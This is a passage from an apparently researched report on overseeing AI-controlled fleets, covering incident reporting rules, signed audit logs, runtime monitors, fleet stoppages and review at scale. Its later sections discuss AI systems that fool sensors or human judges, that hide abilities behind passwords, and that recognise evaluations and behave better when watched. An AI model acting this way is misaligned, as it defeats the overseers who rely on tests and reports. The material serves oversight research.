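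The US crash reporting order, which NHTSA amended in 2025, still requires reports only after a crash. Since June of that year, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, put someone in hospital or involve a pedestrian being hit. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order doesn't cover ordinary traffic violations. The reports also don't show how often cars request help, and none of the companies questioned by Senator Edward J. Markey's office disclosed this.

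California has started to cover violations too. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notices can be used to count violations by the same controller across many cars, but only violations that an officer learns of. The department also proposed rules in April 2025 that would add regular reports on hard braking, system failures and cars that become immobilised, but these would not capture a violation such as driving smoothly past a stopped school bus.

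A draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working group backed in January 2026, would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events. This would cover more than crash reporting does, but the manufacturer would still do the monitoring. Many countries use UN rules to approve new vehicle models, but the United States doesn't take part in that system and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulation would have little direct effect on Waymo in Austin.

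Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to treating the controller as a driver. The company behind a self-driving system is responsible for how it drives, and the regulator can act on a traffic infraction even if nobody is hurt. Companies must supply safety information, and withholding it or giving false information can be a crime. The Act also provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Most of this depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans full implementation for the second half of 2027.

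The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest duties on paper. A high-risk AI system must automatically log events and be designed so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. Companies that use such a system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider must monitor the system's performance after sale and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act has large gaps for fleets. Road vehicles are mostly exempt from its high-risk duties because they have their own approval law. Software that controls batteries could be covered if it is a safety component of the electricity supply. However, a serious incident generally means serious harm, such as an injury or major disruption to infrastructure, so a near miss wouldn't qualify. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing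 them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Rules | What prompts a report | Would they reveal a bus violation without a crash? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US crash order | A crash | No |
| California's police notices | An officer's notice | Yes, if an officer learns of it |
| UN draft regulation | A safety-relevant event that the manufacturer finds | Possibly |
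| Britain's Act | Depends on regulations still to come | Probably, once in operation |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | No |

None of these rules gives the public a regular count of traffic violations per encounter. Such a count would be more useful than data on another category of crash, and companies could start by reporting the violations that bus cameras and road authorities can check.

### Logs that reveal later changes

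Regulators who depend on an operator's records also need to know that nobody has altered them. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system for fleets that combines digital signatures with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different fingerprint, and there is no practical way to create another file with the same one. The log works as follows:

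1. Each machine, program or person signs every message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.
2. Each message includes the hashes of the earlier messages that it acts on, so an order to a robot points back to the plan behind it.
3. At the end of a fixed period, software hashes the messages, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This is called a Merkle root.
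4. The software signs the root, links it to the previous period's record, and shares it with outsiders such as the regulator and the insurer.

If the operator edits an old message, the recalculated root won't match the regulator's copy. The regulator needs to store only about 32 bytes per period, and can check any one of a million messages with 20 further hashes, because each step halves the number of candidates. A typical signature is 64 bytes, so a signature and a hash would add 2% to 5% to the 2-to-5-kilobyte decision records that Temel proposed.

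In Cruise's case, such a log wouldn't have forced anyone to play the rest of the video. But if the car had recorded the video in linked segments, the regulator could have seen that more segments followed the first stop and asked for them.

*Audita* also uses the log to work out who was responsible for an accident. It replays the events without a given message and checks whether the accident still happens. If several messages caused the accident together, each gets a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. The more messages that have to change to prevent the accident, the lower the degree. The degrees needn't add up to 1. In the earlier example of 25 robots in an aisle with a limit of 20, removing any five prevents the detour, so this method would give each robot a responsibility of 1/5, whereas replaying the events without one robot at a time would find no cause.

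Du and Chen tested the system in a simulated robot facility, using accidents modelled on 42 public records of real ones. It assigned responsibility exactly as it should have in every type of accident. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, it assigned no blame, while language models acting as judges always named a culprit, even though they could answer "none". The system also rejected every forged entry, and its verdicts did not change.

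The researchers calculated the right answers using the same definition of responsibility that the system applies, so the perfect score shows only that the software does what they designed it to do in a simulator that can replay events exactly. On less tidy failures, from a team of language models solving arithmetic problems, the system's error was 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language-model judge and 0.22 for the best existing method. The system's verdicts also depend on the duties that somebody writes down in advance. Changing only those duties reversed the finding of fault in about 70% of cases.

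The guarantees hold only if signing keys are never stolen, all influence between the participants passes through the log, and engineers can rerun the software exactly. A real fleet may not meet these conditions. Exact reruns are especially hard for a car in traffic, because nobody can make the other drivers repeat what they did. The log also can't protect a message that its author never sent, or one that the operator changed before the software signed it. Signing on the machine and sharing the root every few minutes would leave less time for tampering, but an operator that controls both the machine and its key could still sign false data.

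A complete log that no one has falsified can still be wrong. If a battery's meter reads 3% high, a signature on the reading proves only that the meter produced it. Du and Chen prove that where people or machines can follow every rule and still make a mistake, an auditor who sees only the log can't both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every harmful error.

A signed log of the incident on East Oltorf Street would contain the car's query, the agent's "No" and the order to drive on, authentic and in the right sequence. An investigator would still have to look at video of the bus to find out that the answer was wrong.

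## Stopping or confining a fleet that misbehaves

An overseer with good reason to think a controller is misbehaving has five main options. The speeds below are rough and exclude the time people need to decide.

| Action | Speed | Who can order it | Harm it may cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop one machine | Seconds | Anyone near the emergency button in a warehouse; the car itself or the operator's staff on a road | Blocks an aisle or lane, strands a passenger |
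| Close an area | Seconds to minutes | A floor supervisor or fleet manager; a regulator can require it | Detours, crowding elsewhere |
| Stop the fleet | Seconds to send, hours to clear up | A senior manager, or a regulator that suspends a permit | Blocked roads, lost service, a shock to the power grid |
| Reverse an update | Hours to weeks | The operator's engineers | Brings back old faults |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Under a second if automatic | Nobody if automatic, otherwise the staff on duty | Slower or less efficient operation |

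The decision can take longer than the action. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service almost an hour after requests for help surged.

Stopping a fleet can also be dangerous. If 600,000 home batteries are each discharging at 5 kilowatts and all stop at once, the grid loses 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's fastest reserves are sized to cover. If the batteries instead reduce their output over ten minutes, the grid loses only 5 megawatts a second, and power plants have time to make up for it.

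### Limits that act without a person

Engineers can set some limits in advance so that nobody has to decide anything during an emergency. For example, Ocado has a rule that a robot needs clearance to enter a square. The control system communicates with each robot ten times a second, according to Ingenia. If the radio link fails, a robot that obeys the rule will stop at the end of its last cleared stretch.

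This protection is weaker if the software that plans routes also grants permissions, because one bug could then clear two robots for the same square. A small separate program could prevent that by recording which robot holds each square and never assigning a square to two robots at once.

Protection relays on the power grid act on their own measurements, not on commands from the company that runs the batteries, so a faulty controller can't override them. But a relay protects only its own part of the network. In the Iberian blackout, each generator disconnection raised the voltage for the generators still connected.

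Capping each device's output is gentler. In the earlier example, the line out of district A can carry 3 megawatts and the homes there use 1, so the district's 1,000 batteries can safely supply a total of 4. If no inverter can deliver more than 4 kilowatts, no command from the controller can overload the line. This cap reduces the batteries' maximum power by a fifth. If the homes might use nothing, the cap would have to be 3 kilowatts. In either case, the cap is useless if the controller can change it.

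### When a monitor should take over

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a complex controller and switches to a simpler backup before the machine crosses a boundary. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Engineers usually can't prove what a large neural network will do, but they may be able to prove that a backup such as full braking works from a certain set of states. The monitor keeps the machine within that set by repeating three steps:

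1. Calculate the worst state the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the main controller commands.
2. Determine whether the backup could still keep the machine inside the boundary from there.
3. If it could, leave the main controller in charge. Otherwise, switch now.

If the backup works from the starting state, each check ensures that it will also work from the next state, so the machine never crosses the boundary.

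Take a robot driving towards the edge of the last square it has permission to enter. It is d metres from the edge and moving at speed v. The monitor checks every T seconds, the main controller can accelerate the robot by at most a, and the brakes slow it by at least b. The monitor should switch when

d ≤ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the farthest the robot could travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 2 metres a second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a = 1 and b = 2, the monitor switches at 1.31 metres. A monitor based only on the current speed would switch at 1 metre, and the robot could overshoot by up to 31 centimetres.

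If the monitor ran in a distant data centre and needed a second for each check, it would have to switch to the backup at 4.75 metres. In a crowded warehouse the backup would then be braking most of the time, so the monitor should run on the robot. It should also require a wider margin to return control than to switch to the backup, or the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

The US Air Force has used a related system in F-16 fighters since 2014. The system takes over and flies an escape manoeuvre when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved more than ten pilots.

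The proof fails if its inputs are wrong or missing. On a wet floor the brakes may be weaker than b, and a driverless taxi that doesn't detect the cones around a closed lane has no value for d. The backup also has to suit the place. Full braking is a good backup on a warehouse floor, but it can cause a collision on a freeway.

### Cooling a data centre

Operators can't just switch off a data centre's cooling, because the servers keep producing heat. In 2018 Google and its AI lab DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient settings that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions when its predictions of their effects were too uncertain.

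The data centre's own control system then checked each instruction against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out. Operators could switch the cooling from AI control back to conventional rules at any time. Google and DeepMind also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Energy savings still rose from about 12% to about 30% after nine months.

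In 2025, Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues reported that they had trained a controller on past operating data and used it to run air-cooling units in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of tests, it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety limit. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with one violation every 28 days, so a data centre would need the independent checks and the fallback as much as Google did.

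### Confining a fault in a warehouse

European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, but in practice one broken robot or fallen object can halt the whole floor. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing only a "dead zone", a small rectangle around the fault. This is meant to supplement the emergency stop when a full halt isn't necessary. The paper also cites earlier work which found that stopping a whole fleet can cause collisions.

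In their model, robots move on a grid along routes that a central planner has already checked for collisions. When the system announces a dead zone, robots whose routes miss it carry on. The researchers compare two strategies for the others:

- Basic handling: a robot follows its route until it enters the zone, then stops and stays there.
- Escape: a robot outside the zone follows the ring of squares around it counterclockwise and rejoins its route on the other side. A robot already inside has to stay, because it may be the source of the trouble.

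Escaping robots run late or early, so they could collide with robots they would otherwise have missed. The proof requires enough spacing in the plan to prevent this. A one-square zone has a ring of 8 squares, and an escaping robot is never more than 8 squares from its planned position, so two robots can come at most 16 squares closer than planned. They can't collide if the plan always keeps them at least 17 squares apart. For a ring of P squares, the required spacing is 2P + 1, so a 3-by-3 zone, which has a ring of 16 squares, requires a spacing of 33.

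The proof covers a single rectangular zone that is away from the edge of the floor and no larger than a preset size. All the robots must move at the same speed, and they can't wait on the ring or replan during the escape. In the model, messages and planning take no time, and there are no people or forklifts.

The researchers simulated 1,000 time steps on a 50-by-50 grid, with 30 runs for each setting. A dead zone appeared about a quarter of the way through. With 15 robots, the fleet finished roughly this many jobs:

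| Strategy | 1-by-1 zone | 3-by-3 zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop every robot | 50 | 50 |
| Basic handling | 210 | 210 |
| Escape, proven spacing (2P + 1) | 74 | 38 |
| Escape, spacing of P + 1 | 120 | 75 |
| Escape, spacing of P/2 | 160 | 125 |

The full stop reduced the number of finished jobs by about 175, so an undisturbed fleet would have finished about 225. Basic handling finished nearly that many because it usually lost only one or two robots.

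The proven escape did badly because robots must always keep their distance, even before any fault. With the smallest zone, only about five of the 15 robots could work at once. With the 3-by-3 zone, the fleet finished fewer jobs than a fleet that stopped permanently a quarter of the way through.

The simulation also overstates how much work is lost in a full stop, because the stopped robots never restart. If staff can clear a fault in ten minutes, a full stop loses ten minutes of work, whereas the proven spacing reduces the fleet's output by two-thirds every day. That spacing makes sense only where robots are almost irreplaceable.

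Closer spacing recovers much of the output, but it has not been proven to prevent collisions. At a spacing of P/2, robots collided in one of the 30 runs (3%) with 25 robots and a one-square zone. No robots collided at P + 1, but 30 runs of one setting without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 10%.

Basic handling seems the most practical option, but healthy robots still drive into the zone. That may be acceptable if the zone contains a broken robot, but not if it contains a fire or an injured worker. The guarantee also doesn't cover collisions inside the zone. Robots could stop outside it, but they might then block routes that the planner had assigned to others.

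### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Li and Woo of Reuters cite a traffic police officer's estimate of at least 100 cars.

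Police reported no injuries, but the stopped cars were a serious danger. According to TechNode (2026), some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and there were several rear-end collisions. Police, rescue teams and company staff went from car to car getting passengers out until the early hours of the morning.

The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one of them, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered, while the app still showed the trip as active. TechNode reports that the cars' SOS buttons failed, though at least one must have worked, because another passenger got an answer within about 20 seconds and was told to get out.

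The only official explanation is a preliminary police finding of "system failure". A city transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still hadn't done so by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

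The main unofficial explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as fact but names no source. Passenger accounts offer some support. A recorded message in Lu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and the car pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could still drive. Baidu's own records would be needed to confirm the explanation.

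Whatever the cause, the case shows that a stopped machine can be unsafe. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable for one car on a quiet street, where a recovery team can arrive in minutes. But if 100 cars stop at once and ten teams need 15 minutes for each, the last car waits two and a half hours. In a fallback stop, a car that can still detect its surroundings and steer should therefore pull over to the roadside, as Zhu also argued. It shouldn't need a server connection to do so.

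China's response went beyond Wuhan. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported in April that the government had stopped issuing new licences for highly automated cars, so companies couldn't expand their fleets or start new tests. The report relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) describes a milder public order, in which the industry ministry told local authorities to carry out self-inspections and strengthen their oversight of road tests.

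The Star, also citing unnamed sources, reports that permits resumed in some cities after a safety review ended in late June. By August, Apollo Go was carrying passengers again in some outer districts of Wuhan.

New Chinese rules address parts of the problem. A mandatory national standard, effective July 2027, specifies when and how a car must perform a fallback stop, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that the standard's June draft required cars to rely on their own software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The final text would address the suspected weakness directly if it keeps that requirement.

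Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration cars focus on recovering stopped cars. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with AI help, describes a requirement to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. That is reasonable for one breakdown but very hard to meet if 100 cars stop at once. The rules also require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. That is far more remote staff per car than Waymo has, but they can't help a car that has lost its connection.

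### Releasing software in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first. Suppose a new version makes taxis enter a closed lane once in 10,000 rides, and each of 4,000 cars gives 20 rides a day. In one week, the company could expect:

| Cars with the new version | Incidents | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 (1%) | 0.56 | 43% |
| 400 (10%) | 5.6 | 99.6% |
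| 4,000 (all) | 56 | Almost 100% |

A week at 1% would probably not reveal the fault, but a further week at 10% almost certainly would, with about six incidents in total instead of 56.

Releasing software in stages works only if somebody notices the incidents before the next stage. The software behind Waymo's school bus recall had reached most of the fleet before the first citation that Waymo linked to that software.

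A small first stage also can't reveal problems that arise only when many machines have trouble at the same time. Forty cars won't overwhelm the remote agents or the recovery teams. An operator can test for these problems by disconnecting a large group of cars on a closed track and seeing where they stop.

Maps and server software need staged releases too, because a mistake in either can affect every car at once. Apollo Go suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily.

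Reversing an update is harder if the fault disables the machines. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. A robot or car can avoid this by keeping the previous version in separate memory and restarting from it when the new one fails. The old version should be one that engineers still consider safe, since going back to it also undoes every fix in the new one.

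## How oversight changes when controllers become more capable

A more capable controller will probably crash less often and need less help. That makes the fleet safer, but overseeing it can still become harder, for four separate reasons:

- There are more decisions, because the controller runs more machines or replans more often, and the operator doesn't hire reviewers at the same rate.
- Failures are rarer, so reviewers have to look at more decisions to find one.
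- People can't judge some of the decisions, even with all the data in front of them, because the plans are too complicated.
- The controller responds to being checked. It may behave better when it is likely to be watched, or choose actions partly for how they will look in the telemetry.

Operators already face two of these problems, the growing number of decisions and the rarity of failures. Most of what researchers know about the other two comes from theory and research on language models.

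### The cost of checking a better controller

By the rule of three, reviewers who want to show that the failure rate is below p need about 3/p decisions without a failure. A tenfold lower rate therefore takes a tenfold larger sample. Suppose a taxi company grows tenfold and its regulator tightens the acceptable failure rate to match:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides per week | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
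| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures per week at that rate | 40 | 40 |
| Clean rides needed to show the rate is lower | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Full-time reviewers for one week, at five minutes per ride | 63 | 625 |

The regulator accepts the same number of failures in both columns, but the company needs ten times as many reviewers to show that it meets the limit.

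Rarer faults also make alarms less informative. In the earlier example of 3,000 machines, about one alarm in 1,600 was real. If faults became ten times rarer and the false alarm rate stayed the same, about one in 16,000 would be real.

The remaining failures may also be harder to find. Engineers tend to fix frequent errors and those that cars report automatically, so more of the errors that remain are ones the controller doesn't detect.

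Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers often study aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. As decisions multiply, people have to spend less effort on single decisions and more on systemic oversight. They can also let AI read much of the data.

### AI that sorts alarms and reads records

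The National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing SEA-IT, a generative AI tool that sorts alarms for grid control rooms. Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of the volume it should handle. The guidance for process plants allows about six an hour. To stay within that limit, the tool would have to condense about 167 alarms into each message.

In Kroposki's example, the tool looks up the alarms, runs simulations on a digital copy of the grid, and checks the operating instructions. It then gives the operator short findings with yes-or-no recommendations. It offers to recalculate the power flows if lines are overloading, and to change power plant output if the frequency is falling. It also warns that an energy emergency may be coming and retrieves the procedure for one.

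A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but the operator sees only one interpretation of the alarms behind it. If the tool attributes an unrelated fault to the storm, the operator may never see that alarm. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists two obstacles that make such mistakes more likely. AI has never trained on some extreme events, and confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of its training. Operators most need help during extreme events. Neither Choi nor Kroposki reports how many important alarms the tool misses. A control room could estimate this by having someone review a random sample of the alarms the tool left out.

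AI is also starting to produce and analyse the studies behind grid decisions. *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu, 2026) describes a system for planning, not live control. A planner asks a question in ordinary language, and the AI writes code for established grid simulators, runs several scenarios in parallel, proposes solutions and writes a report for human review. The software logs every step.

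Leaving the calculations to ordinary simulators is a good choice because a reviewer can rerun the code and get the same answer. But rerunning it won't reveal a dangerous scenario that the AI never tried. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a fair test of the system against human experts.

The case for AI review is much stronger than these early tools suggest. Suppose an AI reviews all 400,000 of the taxi company's weekly rides, and 40 contain a failure. If it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other rides, it gives people about 4,036 rides to check, including 36 of the 40 failures. Checking those rides takes eight or nine reviewers. Checking a random sample of 30,000 rides would take 63 reviewers, and the sample would contain about three failures.

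Reviews of this size are already possible for text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of its AI models at work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

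An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained one of the four incidents. Anthropic found that set while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. A second AI reading the same transcripts couldn't have found the missing incident, because the mistake was in selecting which transcripts to search.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

In the taxi example, the AI misses four failures a week. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged rides has only about a 1% chance of including any of them, so the operator might add a second AI reviewer instead. The second reviewer will help less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

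If each reviewer misses 10% of failures and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second reviewer adds nothing and both miss 10%. In general,

share missed by both = q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With q = 10% and ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so an operator that assumed independence would underestimate the missed failures by a factor of more than five.

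Two studies from 2025 suggest that it is a bad assumption to treat different models' errors as independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

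Neither study gives a value of ρ that an operator could put in the formula. Choosing the same wrong option on an exam is different from overlooking the same fault in a recording, and the models tested are now old. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for reviewers of driving or grid records.

An operator can use planted failures to measure this correlation too. Suppose it plants 200 failures and each reviewer misses 20. If both reviewers missed about two of the same failures, their errors are roughly independent. If they both missed the same 11, the correlation is about 0.5.

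Using different evidence for the second review is probably better than using a different model. Two models given the same video may both mistake a closed lane for an open one, as the car did. A simple program that compares the car's position with the road authority's list of closures would catch the error without interpreting any video.

### When every sensor looks right

More reviewers don't help if the evidence itself is misleading. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this problem with an imaginary guarded vault. An AI operates the vault's many devices to protect a diamond, and people can see the room only through a camera. The system works in three steps:

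1. A predictor takes the recent footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge the predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some plans stop the thief, while others let the thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. All of them produce good footage, so the search has no basis for favoring the plans that stop the thief, and it can select a deceptive plan without any intention to deceive.

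But the predictor can predict the footage correctly only if it somehow accounts for the tampering. So the system contains the information people need but doesn't output it. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report this information.

A fleet could have a similar problem if a battery controller chose its commands by predicting the telemetry that PJM would receive. PJM would rely on the group's total as the vault's owner relies on the camera, and the total can look normal while a local line is overloaded. Today an auditor can still check the meters at the houses. The vault problem arises when there is no such check, or when people can't understand the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser measurements to a person. Both have the same data, but only the drone can work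 out from them where the objects are.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

The starting point is to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has calculated, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers are the same unless the footage fools people, in which case only the direct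 translator reports the theft. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

Researchers have proposed many ways to favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues discuss the first three below, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers the fourth.

| Proposal | Why it might work | Objection |
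| --- | --- | --- |
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and supplies the training answers | The operator knows about tampering that observers would miss | The reporter could imitate a more thorough observer and still miss attacks that no person understands |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People could supply answers to harder questions | The predictor may acquire knowledge much more cheaply than assistants can explain it |
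| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best | They would understand as much as the predictor | The best model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond |
| Training rewards reporters whose answers vary more | A human simulator always answers "yes" when the footage looks good | The reporter could pick at random among situations that fit the footage |

Every proposal fails because Christiano and colleagues reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible case of failure, however unlikely. Their objections therefore show that a reporter could mislead people, but not that it probably would. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved in the worst case and said such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

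Friedl and colleagues have since proved part of the pessimistic case. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and assume the system acts optimally in every situation covered by the proof. If the people or software scoring its answers make mistakes that it can learn to predict, it will learn to give the answers they would mark as correct. Even if the scoring is perfect during training, the system may learn to do this if the scorers would make mistakes in some other situation. So no training method that looks only at behaviour can guarantee honesty.

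This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but it doesn't show how often training would do so. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal calculations.

Experiments with such methods have gone fairly well. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) cites their finding that a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal signals, could often recover the right answer anyway. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between the model's performance with and without "Bob" in the text. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%. The drop matters because overseers would most want a probe for questions they can't answer themselves.

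*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more recent success with models that hid their abilities, for example by performing well only when a prompt included a password. Researchers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance by training the models on worked examples from a weaker model and then using the weaker model to score their answers.

In both experiments the researchers caused the concealment themselves, so they knew what to look for. Knowledge a controller picks up during ordinary training may be harder to find, and people may have no word for it.

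Another approach is to vary the quality of the scoring. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how good its evaluator is, then, once it is in use, asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This might work if the model extrapolates well, but nobody can supply an ideal evaluator during training, so Friedl and colleagues' objection seems to apply too.

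### Controllers that recognise a test

A test is representative only if the controller would do the same thing outside it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes the institute's tests of new AI models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the episodes in one evaluation, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

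The 96% doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might suspect a test just as often during real work. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measurement, in which Anthropic examined the model's internal signals during its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large these effects are, or whether they make the model look better or worse.

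A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly reasoned that real people were simulated.

If a controller behaved better in tests than in normal driving, the tests could greatly understate its failure rate. Suppose an operator stages 3,000 false lane closures and the cars handle all of them correctly. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the controller recognised 96% of the closures as staged and took special care with them, only the other 120 are evidence of how it normally drives. The upper bound is then 3/120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher.

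Spot checks of ordinary rides are harder for a controller to recognise than staged tests. If reviewers choose recordings at random after the rides are over, the controller cannot tell which ones they will watch. If the choice is predictable, for example because reviewers look only at rides with hard braking or at the first week after an update, a controller could do well on every reviewed ride and badly on the rest. Comparing failure rates in staged tests with those in similar, randomly chosen rides would reveal any large difference.

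Cars have already passed tests by behaving differently when tested, although people programmed them to do it. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The deception began to be exposed in 2014, after researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of cars in normal driving.

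The evidence that AI can recognise tests unprompted concerns language models, and there is none yet for the controllers of taxis, warehouse robots or batteries. Some driving models, such as Alpamayo, can write out their reasons, so researchers could start by searching those for mentions of tests. For a controller that produces no text, they would need to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in normal operation. Such a controller might also behave differently in tests without any concept of a test, for example because staged cones look newer than those on ordinary roads.

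### Which methods still work

| Method | More decisions | Rarer failures | Decisions people can't judge | Controller responds to checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fleet totals | Work: computers add up any number | Weak: one failure barely moves an average | Weak: people may not know which total matters | Fail if the controller can improve the total without improving the result |
| Anomaly detection | Works if the false alarm rate falls | Weak: nearly all alarms are false | Weak: people can't tell unusual from wrong | Weak: harmful actions can look normal |
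| Requests for help | Work if each machine asks less often | Weak: the remaining errors may come without doubt | Fail: the agent has no better answer | Weak: the controller decides when to ask |
| Explanations | Work if AI sorts them first | Useful once someone has found a failure | Work only if they are easier to check than the decision | Weak: the reason may suit the reader and not be faithful |
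| Spot checks | Work: the sample needn't grow with the fleet to measure a rate | Costly: a tenfold lower rate takes a tenfold sample | Fail: reviewers can't score the sample | Work if people choose at random afterwards; staged tests may mislead |
| Outside evidence | Works if the instruments cover the larger fleet | Strong for the violations they record | Works if the harm is visible | Strong if the controller can't influence or predict the instruments |
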